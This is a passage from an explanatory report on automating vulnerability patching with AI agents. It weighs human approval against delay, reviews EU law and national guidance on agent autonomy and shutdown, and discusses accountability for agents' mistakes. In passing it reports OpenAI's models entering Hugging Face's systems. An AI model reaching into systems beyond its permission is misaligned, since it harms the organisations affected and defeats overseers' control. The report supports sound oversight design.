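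| Updates installed by default | Moderate | Silent updates patched half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, manual ones in 41 |
| Automatic patch validation | Weak | One benchmark and one vendor's figures |
| Formal verification with models | Weak | One vendor's proofs for 123 code libraries, for inputs of limited size |
| Proof required with each report | Weak | Two reward programmes adopted it, with no measured effect |
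| Least privilege | Weak | Expert advice |

A weak grade means that the evidence is thin, but the defence may still work well. The moderate grade for model-written patches is based on which patches maintainers accepted and does not show how many were correct. None of the tests behind the grades involved an attacker using a language model.

Automatic updates are the closest precedent for letting software make changes on its own. Lbath and colleagues advise operators to install updates by default and to merge automatic component updates once they pass tests. But these updates usually install a version that someone else has already released, whereas an agent's patch is new code.

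### Is human approval too slow?

Some practitioners argue that people can't approve every change at the rate agents produce them. GitLab points out that organisations now typically take 43 days to fix a known exploited flaw. In a British government trial of AI models for cyber defence, described in *When AI leaves the lab*, agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could validate them.

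Waiting also costs money. In the earlier example, a published flaw carries a 0.1% daily chance of a $2 million break-in, so each day of delay costs the company $2,000 on average. The table assumes that approval takes three days, that reviewers catch 70% of harmful changes and that the company installs each change immediately.

| Change | Harmful share | Loss if harmful | Damage that approval prevents | Cost of waiting, published flaw | Cost of waiting, private flaw |
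|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length check | 5% | $20,000 | $700 | $6,000 | $600 |
| Login change | 1% | $2 million | $14,000 | $6,000 | $600 |

If the length check fixes a published flaw, the company should merge it first and review it afterwards, even though a 5% failure rate is ten times the limit set earlier. If the flaw is still private, waiting for approval does about as much harm as it prevents. The login change is worth holding for approval in either case.

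Other steps often take longer than approval, though. The 43 days run until an organisation has fully dealt with the flaw, so they include finding the affected machines and installing the update. Chrome fixed reports credited to AI in a median of 16 to 26 days while its developers still reviewed the patches its agents wrote. Volunteers can't match that pace, but curl's maintainers would still have to judge reports if patches were merged automatically.

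The opposing view is that it is too early to remove approval while wrong patches still pass the checks. Of Codex's patches that passed every PatchBench check, 7.1% left part of the cause unfixed. At that rate, a trial of 600 such patches would find about 43 failures, but a trial of that size must find none to meet a 0.5% limit.

But PatchBench uses unusually hard flaws, and developers also leave some fixes incomplete. A company should therefore compare its agent with its current process, including the mistakes that process makes.

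How a patch fails also matters. Adding a new vulnerability leaves the company less secure than before. If the patch breaks nothing and only fails to fix the flaw, the result is no worse than another week of waiting, provided the company keeps the case open and the patch does not reveal the flaw to outsiders.

Few who want more speed propose ending review altogether. GitLab keeps developers reviewing fixes and gives agents more autonomy only as the controls at each stage prove reliable. Even if Google ends its own review of CodeMender's patches, maintainers will still decide what to merge. CSET considers human oversight essential for validating highly complex or safety-critical code. Present evidence supports letting an agent merge narrow, reversible types of fix for which a company has its own record of results, but not dropping approval everywhere.

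### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers makers of software and connected devices. As adopted, its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that becomes aware of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These duties do not apply to a flaw that an agent finds but nobody exploits.

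The Act's other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, test their products regularly and distribute security updates. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an outside component must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. As more manufacturers use agents, this duty could add to volunteer maintainers' backlogs, though more of the reports should come with a patch.

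These rules do not address AI agents. They don't require a person to approve a patch, but a manufacturer is still responsible under them if its agent writes a bad one. They also don't specify whether a manufacturer "becomes aware" of an attack when its agent detects it or only when an employee reads the alert. A cautious manufacturer would count the 24 hours from when the agent detects the attack.

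The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. Firms that the authorities select must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, a red team uses intelligence about real attackers to simulate an attack on live systems that support critical functions. Testers need proven expertise, a good reputation, insurance, and either certification or a formal code of conduct.

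These DORA conditions were written for people and firms, and DORA does not address whether an agent could meet them. A bank can use agents as tools during such a test and run them between tests, but weekly agent runs do not replace the test.

### What official guidance adds

Guidance on agents is more specific than these laws, but it is voluntary. The joint guidance that CISA announced in May 2026 advises organisations to expand an agent's autonomy in phases and to cut it back after failures. In July, after OpenAI's models had entered Hugging Face's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should grow only as confidence and assurance mature. Neither document gives a failure rate or a number of trials that would justify moving to the next phase, so each organisation has to set its own thresholds.

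Britain's NCSC has published several pieces of advice:

- In May it told organisations to start small and plan for failure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports.
- It also warned them not to rush into using AI to find vulnerabilities before asking what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.
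- On 20 August, after several incidents with AI models, it issued interim advice on isolation, human oversight and tightly controlled access, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.
- The August advice also calls for an emergency shutdown and for a way to attribute each action to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

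NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It covers AI in general and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Three of the six researchers who graded the 15 defences work at NIST, but their preprint is not NIST guidance.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Suppose one agent finds a flaw, another writes the patch and a third checks it, but the merged fix exposes customers' private photographs. The joint guidance warns that in such a chain it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. It advises organisations to assign responsibility for errors and to define legal accountability in their policies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, written for Australian government agencies, also calls for humans to be accountable for what agents do and for records that reviewers can trace to each agent's actions.

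Before the photo company gives an agent more freedom, it should name who owns the permission, who can withdraw it and who responds to alarms at night. If the agent merges changes alone, the owner of the permission is responsible for them, because that person decided that nobody needed to look first. A reviewer who approves a change takes on part of the responsibility, but so does a manager who allows only a few minutes for each patch, since blaming the reviewer alone would not make the software safer.

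The company should also record why it granted each permission, including the trial results, the limit it chose and the model version. After an accident, investigators can then tell whether the agent exceeded its permission, the permission was too broad, or the evidence no longer applied because the model had changed. Whatever they find, the company still has to meet its legal duties. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, those duties fall on the manufacturer, and under DORA, a financial firm's management body has ultimate responsibility for the firm's technology risk.
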